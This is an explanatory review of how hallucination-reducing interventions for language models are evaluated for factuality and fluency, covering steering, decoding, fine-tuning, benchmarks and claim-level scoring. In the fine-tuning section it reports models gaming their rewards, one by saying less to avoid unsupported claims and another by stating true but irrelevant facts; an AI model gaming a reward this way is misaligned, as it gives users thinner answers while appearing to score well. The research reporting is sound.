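# Measuring whether reducing hallucination in language models harms fluency

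## Interventions, hallucination and the two qualities being measured

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text usually reads well, but it sometimes contains hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the model's given source does not support. An intervention is any change to a model, its decoding (the procedure that picks the words) or its output that is meant to alter the model's behaviour, in this case to reduce hallucination. Researchers have proposed many such interventions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) draws on 116 works to cover only the methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Some interventions also make the text repetitive, evasive or thin, so evaluating one requires measuring at least two qualities, whether the text is true and whether it still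 reads well.

Suppose someone asks three versions of a model for the capital of Australia. The first answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which has been the seat of government since 1901." This is fluent, but both claims are false. The second answers, "Canberra capital it is the Australia of capital is Canberra," which gives the correct city in garbled English. The third answers, "I have no comment," which is fluent and says nothing false about Australia, but is useless to the person who asked.

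Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the world, and the Sydney answer lacks it. Fluency is how well formed and natural a text is, regardless of whether it is true, and the Canberra answer lacks that. Informativeness is how much of the requested information an answer supplies. An answer can be true and fluent without being informative. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always answers "No comment" would therefore be perfectly truthful, so the test scores informativeness separately. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers both true and informative to only 21%; a human participant managed 94% and 87%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave the true but uninformative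 answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest gave the false answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Instructions to human graders often separate fluency from accuracy in the same way. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, tells graders to judge fluency by the flow of language, not the accuracy of the content. *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, has annotators mark a correct but disfluent answer as free of hallucination. Other evaluations are less careful about the distinction. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three that all report "fluency". One barely defines the term, one uses it to mean grammatical correctness, and one asks whether the text is both grammatical and logical. To interpret a claim that an intervention "preserves fluency", readers need to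 know which meaning the evaluators used.

"Hallucination" is also defined inconsistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word to confident errors, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The definition matters more for a hedged wrong guess, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney", than for a plain "I don't know", which asserts nothing false.

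Other definitions include fluency. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe hallucination as content that is fluent and syntactically correct but inaccurate or unsupported. Taken literally, this definition would let an intervention reduce hallucination by making false statements ungrammatical. That is a good reason to leave fluency out of the definition and measure it separately.

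### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called internal states or activations. The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the token "Canberra" might get 60% and "Sydney" 30%. A decoding rule then chooses a token, which is added to the input for the next step. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens, and beam search tracks several candidate texts and keeps the one with the highest overall probability.

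This loop has no step that checks the sentence against the facts. Greedy decoding and sampling also can't revise earlier tokens, so once "Sydney" is in the text, the model continues from it, and the most likely continuation is a fluent sentence about the wrong city. A small disturbance can grow in the same way, because one odd token becomes part of the context for the next.

### Where an intervention can act

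Huang sorts the methods that do not alter the trained model by what they change: the evidence in the prompt, the token scores, the internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. Fine-tuning, which alters the model's weights (its learned parameters) through further training, is a sixth family. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey organised by stages of development, calls all of these "mitigation", its term for anything done after a model's main training, and keeps "prevention" for earlier measures such as better data.

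Of these interventions, changing the evidence is probably the least likely to harm fluency. A search system finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt, and the model then generates as usual, so there is little reason for the grammar to suffer. On FreshQA, a test that includes questions whose answers change over time, adding organised search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points under strict grading, according to the figures Huang collects. The content can still be wrong, however. Search results may be out of date, and when a question needs two steps, a mistake about the intermediate person or place can lead later searches to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

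Interventions on token scores usually work by contrasting two sets of predictions. Context-aware decoding computes the probabilities with and without the supplied passage, then boosts the tokens that the passage made more likely. DoLa compares the model's final layer with an earlier one. But the ratio between two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny, so a method that doesn't first rule out implausible candidates can promote a word to which the model gave a very low probability. Other variants contrast the model with a deliberately weakened copy. Huang notes that the copy may have lost ordinary language competence along with the unwanted bias, in which case the contrast changes word choice for reasons unrelated to truth.

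Activation steering acts earlier, inside the layers, by adding a vector to the model's internal states or otherwise editing them while the model generates text. The vector might be the average difference between states recorded on true and on false statements, and the intervention strength sets how far each edit moves the model from its normal behaviour. This family of interventions poses the most obvious risk to fluency. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that as the strength grows, or as edits accumulate over many tokens, the states drift away from those the model normally produces, so the later layers receive unfamiliar input. Steering also suppresses highly probable continuations, and the model can end up repeating itself.

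Zohrabi and colleagues generated 500 captions with LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, using greedy decoding. They then repeated the test with an edit to the attention weights (the numbers that set how much the model draws on each part of its input). Other researchers had proposed this approach to tie captions more closely to the picture. With the edit, the longest repeated stretch in a caption grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. Captions became slightly longer, at 96 tokens instead of 91, and used fewer distinct tokens. For a picture of a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes, which the unedited model described sensibly, the edited model produced "rice pilaf with rice and rice pilaf with rice" and kept repeating itself. The team chose this extreme case for illustration and was promoting a rival method that leaves the model's internals alone, but average repetition also rose. *What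 Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when steering for personality traits and personas rather than accuracy, with a coherence score of 49.3 under steering against about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour.

An intervention can also correct a draft after the model has written it. The corrected text may stay grammatical while its content changes or shrinks. Huang reports a comparison of two editing systems, EFEC and RARR, that worked on the same drafts with the same retrieved evidence. On answers to questions from the Natural Questions collection, EFEC raised the score for support by sources by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16% of cases. RARR preserved the intent in 90% but raised the support score by only 8.0 points, so EFEC would look better if support were the only measure. Zohrabi and colleagues used a simpler method, deletion. A detector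 marked objects that were probably not in the picture, and GPT-5 removed them from the caption. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% under greedy decoding. One five-sentence description of a kitchen counter was cut to two sentences. Another description ended with "It appears inviting for a celebration", where the "It" no longer refers to anything in particular.

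Interventions on the decision to answer let the model decline when its answer looks unreliable, which is called abstention. The refusal will be fluent but less informative than an answer. Some of that loss is avoidable. If a document gives the location of an event but not its date, a system can give the location and decline to give the date instead of refusing the whole question.

Fine-tuning can do any of this damage, because the model learns whatever behaviour the reward favours. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of one if no sentence in the answer lacked support and zero otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 0.214 to 0.412, but a checklist score for how much of the needed information the answers covered fell from 0.459 to 0.334, and the average answer went from 16 factual sentences to under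 12. The reward penalised unsupported content but not missing content, so saying less was the safe policy. The damage also spread to tasks where grounding was not the goal, such as creative writing, where the model's win rate against a fixed competitor dropped by about half.

Rewarding a model for stating more facts brings a different problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that earned such a reward by making general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. Its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with those of the model before this training. The win rate was 54.4% with a reward for accuracy and relevance, and 45.7% when the researchers also rewarded detail. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five published fine-tuning methods, all retrained on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.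 None was significantly better overall than the base model. With one method, FactGRPO, 36% of the biographies contained irrelevant but supported claims, while the model trained with another, FAITH, answered requests for long texts with a single word. These results are not encouraging, although the comparison is a little unfair to FactGRPO, which got about a tenth of the training its inventors gave it.

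### Faithful to a source, or true of the world

The definition of hallucination above covers failures of faithfulness or factuality, and these two requirements can conflict. Faithfulness is a statement's agreement with a supplied source, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is its agreement with the world, regardless of the source. In an example from Huang, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and the question is who holds it today. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful but factually wrong. A model that gives the current holder's name is right, but the passage does not support its answer. If the question had been who held the office according to the document, copying the name would have been correct.

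An intervention that improves faithfulness can therefore make factuality worse. If a passage contains a wrong date, that date may well be the token whose probability depends most on the passage. Context-aware decoding will then boost it, making the answer more faithful to the passage but more likely to be false.

The mismatch also occurs when a statement is true but missing from the source. Alansari and Luqman imagine a model that is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be accurate, but it is not in the reference (the stored answer that an evaluator compares with the output). Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that this is a practical problem in open question answering. On a faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination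 if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. On a factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. They had people label 900 answers by the factual criterion and compared automatic labels with the results. Methods that in effect checked for support in the reference erred mostly by labelling as hallucinations answers that people had accepted. The stricter faithfulness criterion is often the right one for summaries, where the model is supposed to assert only what the source supports.

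Belz and colleagues sort qualities partly by what an evaluator has to look at. An evaluator can judge fluency from the output alone, but needs the source as well to judge faithfulness. Judging factuality means checking the output against facts about the world, which is by far the hardest of the three to do.

### The measurement question

An evaluation of an intervention should establish whether falsehoods fell and what else changed. Both require comparing the altered model with the original on the same prompts, and neither can be judged against a fully trustworthy standard. Much goes wrong even before that difficulty arises, because a single score can rise for several reasons.

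In one TruthfulQA experiment that Huang re-examines, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined figure rose because the share of informative answers increased from 69.0% to 92.4%. The model answered more questions and gave more false answers, a result some users may still prefer. In a separate experiment, an edit to selected attention heads (components within a layer) raised the same combined figure from 30.5% to 42.3%, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, the ability that perplexity measures.

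Standard tests may not catch the damage either. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that declines in knowledge and fluency scores do not predict the loss of coherence under steering. Accuracy scores can also become meaningless. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) steered several models and graded each answer by its similarity to stored correct and incorrect answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the steered outputs the researchers inspected were repetition rather than language, but the grading procedure still scored them. A fluency filter applied before grading would have caught many of these, but the researchers left that for future work.

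## Why there is no gold standard

To check whether a grading procedure works, evaluators need something more reliable to compare it with. A gold standard is a label or measurement they treat as correct for this comparison, like the answer key for an exam. Researchers usually test automatic hallucination scores against human labels, but those labels can be wrong too.

For open-ended text, such as a biography or a research report, a gold standard would have to meet four requirements. It would have to give a correct verdict on every claim. Competent judges would have to agree with it, because otherwise the result would depend on which judges the evaluator chose. It would have to stay valid long enough to compare results from one year to the next. And it would have to be practical to use repeatedly, because testing an intervention at five strengths on 500 prompts means grading 2,500 answers,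 plus 500 from the unaltered model.

The first demand is hard to meet even when individual verdicts are usually right. If each verdict is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting every verdict right on a thirty-claim answer is 0.97^30, or about 40%.

The argument that nothing available meets these demands runs as follows:

1. The verdicts have to come from somewhere. The main candidates are reference answers that someone wrote in advance, human annotators, external sources such as Wikipedia or search results, and LLM judges (language models that score the output of other models).
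2. Each candidate makes mistakes, goes out of date or costs too much.
3. Combining them helps but does not solve the problem, because they are not independent. Annotators look things up in Wikipedia, for example, and LLM judges learned from it.
4. Some judgements, including many about fluency, have no single right verdict for any of these candidates to supply.

Better tools could make the candidates more accurate or cheaper, but they could not create a single right verdict where none exists.

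### Written reference answers

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how good written references can be. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One person wrote each question and answer, a second answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change, so writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where".

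A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. After setting aside mistakes by this person and by the automatic grader, the team found real problems with 2.8% of the questions. For one, History.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another, about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, had two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

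In *SimpleQA Verified*, a later team at Google (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found more problems. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then compared sources and dropped another 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This is about four times the rate that Wei and colleagues estimated, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The Google team had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a good model will appear to fail a question whose reference answer is wrong.

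Haas and colleagues also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, so any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, with the same model and the same set of questions. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell this increase from a two-point gain caused by an intervention.

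Label errors also spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in two benchmarks into later ones whose builders treated the original labels as correct. The errors were faulty reasoning in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrong answer keys in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors in 14 fact-checking benchmarks, which pair a document with a statement and record whether the document supports it. Language models re-checked the labels of 1,749 examples, and people inspected the 344 where a model had made a good case against the label. They judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the 1,749) and another 159 examples ambiguous (9.1%). The true numbers are probably higher, since nobody inspected the examples where the models agreed with the label.

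Correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the systems. MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checker, fell from second to fifth of nine. However, language models had picked out the suspect labels, so the corrections may favour the way language models judge, even though the team excluded the four models that did the re-checking.

For long answers, any written reference will also be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance every true statement a model might make.

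### Human annotators

Researchers commonly treat human judgement as the gold standard for hallucination, but they ask annotators to judge different things. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., INLG 2025) surveys this practice. The team screened 12,418 papers from major conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms appeared, scanned the top 150 and kept 61, which contained 64 separate human evaluations. Almost half concerned summarisation. The ranking favours papers that discuss the subject at length, so the typical paper is probably less well documented.

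Most of the evaluations checked a text against its source. Seven papers used external knowledge, and for 11 the survey team could not tell what the annotators had compared the text with. Twenty-four papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 divided it into several types or degrees. Five gave no definition. One medical evaluation counted missing information as well as incorrect information. In another, annotators had to mark a text down for a single incorrect statement, and their instructions included the note "gibberish also gets this". Under that rule, an intervention that garbled a true answer would appear to have caused a hallucination.

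Procedures varied as much as definitions. Annotators sorted texts into categories in 28 evaluations, rated them on a scale in 14 and marked the offending words in 12. Guidelines were available for 46 of the 64 evaluations, but only six included examples. Over 60% reported no quality checks, such as a pilot study or training for the annotators. Twenty-seven gave no figure for agreement between annotators, and only two reported low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that teams with poor agreement chose not to report it. With so much variation, human-measured hallucination rates from different papers can't safely be compared.

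Even careful, well-qualified people can be poor checkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in long research reports written by AI. The specialists had proposed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published, and picked the three reports out of six that they felt most confident about. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which were claims with known answers mixed in with the rest. They still got only 60.8% of these claims right. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so most of the mistakes must have been on those.

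The specialists did much better as auditors. In three further rounds, AI agents challenged the existing labels and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept each change. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Specialists switched from a wrong verdict to an agent's correct one on 22.4% of these claims, and from a correct verdict to an agent's wrong one on 2.8%.

This is a real improvement, but not a gold standard. About one hidden claim in eleven was still wrong, and the labels now depended partly on language models. Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes each. The team treats its labels as permanently open to challenge, which seems sensible, but a score is then meaningful only alongside the benchmark version that produced it.

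### External sources

Annotators and automatic checkers both rely on reference works, and these contradict themselves. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. This is a lower bound on the rate of contradictions, since the system may have missed some, and it leaves out errors that no other article contradicts.

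A Wikipedia table dates François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title as Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, the year he was born, but he received the duchy in 1515. A checker that stops at the first relevant page could accept or reject the same claim depending on which page it finds. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions of this kind for 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, labels as supported.

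Benchmark builders still depend heavily on Wikipedia. It was a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions, and the test of recalled facts in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires every answer to be supported by Wikipedia. The test also excludes facts that change over time unless they are tied to a date, which keeps the answers stable.

Searching the wider web brings in more sources, but they may not be independent. Huang's review of interventions points out that several retrieved passages may all derive from one article, in which case their agreement confirms very little. A search can also miss existing evidence. SAFE, a checker that relies on short extracts from Google results, recognised only 41% of the supported claims in the DeepFact benchmark.

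### LLM judges

LLM judges are attractive mainly because of their low cost. The 2025 survey found them in one hallucination paper from 2023 and 40 from 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of hallucination papers that mentioned human evaluation fell from 64% to 44%.

One way to make a judge model more reliable is to give it the reference answer, but the judge may not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges only had to decide whether a candidate answer matched the reference they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones, about the same as guessing. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when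 the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could evidently follow the procedure but let their own answers override the reference.

Random replacements were sometimes absurd, but GPT-4o still scored 77.1% with plausible wrong answers. GPT-5's score fell only 2.3 points even with the random replacements, so this failure may matter much less for newer judges. But a judge that grades open-ended text without a reference can check claims only against what it learned in training, which may include the same error it is supposed to catch.

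LLM judges are also inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also reports that judges are inconsistent between runs. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct errors that a judge makes repeatedly, such as marking the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia as true.

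### Three problems with one name

The phrase "no gold standard" covers three situations, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the truth is available but takes a lot of work to check. For many claims in a research report, a specialist with enough time could find the relevant papers and settle the matter. The evaluator can improve accuracy by doing more checking, or can check a sample carefully and use it to statistically correct a measurement that takes less work.

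In other cases the checker cannot find out whether a claim is true. If two web pages give different dates for when Nixon left the Naval Reserve, a person who has only those pages cannot tell which is right. Asking ten more people to read the same pages won't help, but a better source might, if one exists. Until someone finds it, the correct label is "unknown", and a form that offers only "true" and "false" introduces errors by forcing the checker to guess.

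Even a checker with all the relevant facts can sometimes defend more than one verdict. Suppose a document gives a figure as 1000.3 and a statement gives it as 1000. Whether the document supports the statement depends on how much precision matters. Neither further research nor a more expert annotator will settle that, so someone has to choose a rule.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this last situation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They define rating indeterminacy as a situation where a single rater could reasonably give more than one rating. This can happen because the rater lacks context (ambiguity) or because the instructions do not fully define the quality being rated (vagueness). It differs from disagreement between raters, since one rater alone can be undecided.

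Most evaluations make raters choose one option, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 people judge whether a sentence is fluent, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. Perhaps 60 thought only "yes" was reasonable and 40 thought only "no" was. Or perhaps 20 thought only "yes" was reasonable, and the other 80 would have accepted either answer and split evenly. The totals are the same, but in the second case nobody thought the sentence was clearly disfluent. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the task specifies what raters should do when several options apply. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or letting raters select every rating they find reasonable.

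The rating format affects which LLM judge an evaluator chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen using ratings that allowed several answers.

### Why fluency has no single verdict

Fluency falls mostly under this last problem. The relevant evidence is in the text itself, and reading a few sentences takes little time, so if two attentive readers still disagree, they most likely have different standards. "The team are confident" is normal in British English but sounds wrong to many Americans. A sentence that suits a contract would be unnatural in a text message. The definition of fluency does not specify which readers a text should seem natural to, or for what purpose.

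Guerdan and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges included the fluency ratings from SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by people. When a judge gave a negative rating, the estimated probability that it would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on a standard measure of agreement with people, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries would have been off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This calculation assumes that each human rater would have accepted only the rating they gave, because nobody asked them about alternatives. Both models are now old, but even with a more capable judge, someone would still have to decide what counts as fluent.

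Evaluators can still detect severe damage to fluency without a gold standard. Any competent reader would reject the garbled sentence about Canberra and the caption that keeps repeating "rice pilaf". Small losses are harder to detect because reasonable readers disagree about text that has become slightly stiff or repetitive. A more precise rule, such as counting only grammatical errors, would increase agreement but narrow what the score measures.

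### Short questions with one answer

Some questions do come close to having a gold standard. Competent judges agree that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and comparing an answer with one stored word is easy. Wei and colleagues estimate SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%, and when they read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. Because the model gets the same questions with and without an intervention, a few bad labels are unlikely to hide a large change in accuracy.

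However, these questions have one answer because their writers removed those that didn't, and even a correct reference answer doesn't always determine the grade. For example, the reference answer to how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour is 200. One model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, and Haas and colleagues list replies of this kind among those that the original grader scored inconsistently.

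It is also an open question, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long, fact-filled ones. A one-word answer contains almost no text in which to measure fluency. An intervention could leave the answer "Canberra" unchanged and still make the model repeat itself halfway through a biography. The questions with the most reliable answers are therefore poorly suited to measuring how an intervention affects the writing.

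## Scoring factual accuracy

An evaluator scoring factual accuracy must choose whether to judge whole answers, sentences or single claims, and whether to check them against stored answers, supplied documents, an encyclopedia or web search results. Either choice can change which version of a model looks more accurate.

Scoring larger units of text gives lower scores, because long texts mix true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. A long answer is even less likely than a sentence to be entirely right. Marking whole answers as right or wrong can also hide an improvement, since an answer with nine false claims and an answer with one both fail.

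The choice of reference can change scores just as much. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and two of the five fine-tuned models that had scored below the original model now scored above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

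These scores measure faithfulness to a body of evidence, but evaluators use them to estimate factuality. Min and colleagues deliberately chose to test whether a source that users trust supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true.

### Grading short answers

When a question has one stored answer, the crudest graders compare its words with those in the model's answer. Some require an exact match, while others give partial credit for shared tokens. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that token scores depend on how the software divides words, and that overlap does not measure correctness. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words with the right answer. Checking whether one string contains another is not much more reliable. FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, was trained using a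 rule that accepted any answer contained in the stored one, so an incomplete answer could pass.

Most evaluators now give the question, the stored answer and the model's reply to an LLM judge, which marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The usual scores are the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The second can rise because the model attempts fewer questions. Scores also depend on the judge. Amatya and colleagues graded the same TruthfulQA answers with GPT-4o and then with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and up to a third of the labels changed. The original model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, though the same two methods scored much lower than the others under both judges. Evaluators therefore need to use the same judge for an intervention and its baseline.

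A reply can also contain the right answer and something false. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is "Canberra, which has been the seat of government since 1901". The city is right, but parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927. FreshQA, the test of changing facts, defines two ways to grade such a reply. Relaxed grading is based only on the main answer, so the reply is correct, while under strict grading the false date makes it incorrect. SimpleQA's instructions are relaxed about this kind of error, because they require a reply to contain the stored answer and not contradict it, and the wrong date does not contradict "Canberra".

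The two rules can give different results for the same intervention. Strict accuracy may rise if the intervention stops the model from adding doubtful details, or fall if it makes the model chattier, while relaxed accuracy may not change in either case. Reporting both would show whether the change was in the main answers or in the additions. However, strict grading needs more than the stored answer, because "Canberra" can't be used to check a date. The grader has to look the date up or rely on memory, which is a small version of claim-by-claim scoring.

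### Scoring a long text claim by claim

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics." Claim-based scoring would typically handle this in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims. Here they are "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics".
2. Make each claim understandable alone, in this case by replacing "She" with "Marie Curie".
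3. Find evidence for each claim, such as passages from an encyclopedia.
4. Label each claim as supported or unsupported. The first claim is supported. The second is not, because Curie's 1911 prize was in Chemistry.
5. Combine the labels. One of the two claims is supported, so the score is 50%.

FActScore made this procedure popular in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. People then corrected these statements and checked them against Wikipedia. The average share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These averages exclude cases where the system declined to answer. Accuracy was lower for less famous people and for facts later in the text, which is another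 reason to be wary of judging a model only on short answers.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also automated it. A search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model reads them, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?". The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are more reasonable for biographies than for political commentary, for example, although Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. The team also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, and in several cases the evidence against the claim was that the article omitted something it should have mentioned.

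SAFE, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2024, checks claims with Google Search, so it can score texts on more subjects than a checker limited to Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague claims (the second step above) and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only verifiable claims. It reads the surrounding sentences as it splits the text into claims, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check dropped too many claims that should have been scored.

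Most newer work still builds on these methods. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and Amatya and colleagues both use VeriScore. *FactReasoner* (2025) still splits text into claims but assesses them with probabilistic reasoning. *FactCorrector* (2026), which repairs long answers, also scores them by their supported claims. The evidence can come from Wikipedia, Google Search or a private collection of documents.

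### Precision, length and F1@K

If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/T. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its precision by saying less, and recommended also reporting the average number of facts per answer and the share of questions the model declined.

The FActScore software also has a length penalty. The default threshold is ten facts, or roughly two sentences, according to the software's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. If an answer has fewer than ten facts, the code multiplies its score by e^(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of facts, so an answer with five facts, all supported, scores 37% instead of 100%. An answer with ten facts receives no penalty, even if the unaltered model would have given thirty. The penalty lowers the scores of one-line replies, but it would miss most of the shortening that an intervention might cause.

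The SAFE team proposed F1@K, which also gives credit for quantity. The evaluator chooses a number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Recall at K is S/K, capped at 1, so supported claims beyond K don't raise it. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two.

Suppose a baseline model makes 30 claims in an answer, 21 of them supported. After an intervention it makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported.

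| | Baseline | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 30 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 21 | 9 |
| Unsupported claims | 9 | 1 |
| Precision | 70% | 90% |
| Recall at K = 20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| F1@K, K = 20 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| F1@K, K = 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The intervention clearly succeeds on precision but clearly fails on F1@K with K = 20, because the answer has only 9 of the 20 supported claims that the evaluator wanted. It succeeds again with K = 10, and the ranking of the two versions reverses between K = 11 and K = 12. The right verdict depends on whether the reader wanted a short or a long answer, which can't be determined from the claims.

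*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a very similar result from training models on their own texts after removing claims that the model's internal states suggested were false. For biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, while the average answer shrank from 63.1 claims to 10.5. The shrinkage was partly deliberate, because the researchers limited the number of claims in the training texts to compare methods at similar lengths. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen claims still reached 53.4% precision, with 12.5 claims per answer, so about half of the gain came without selecting claims for truth. Both trained models also declined over a quarter of the requests, which the original model almost never did.

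The raw counts are often more informative than either ratio. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) plotted correct facts against incorrect ones and counted a method as a strict improvement only if it produced more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. Most of the methods they tested improved one count and worsened the other. The exception was a model trained to prefer answers with higher FActScores. In the worked example, the intervention removes eight unsupported claims but also twelve supported ones, so it is not a strict improvement. A reader who cares mostly about avoiding errors might still want it.

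### What K assumes

Evaluators need K because they usually have no list of everything a good answer should say. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants. Evaluators often set it to the median number of claims in the answers they have collected, so it reflects what the models wrote rather than what a user wants. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls this constant "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

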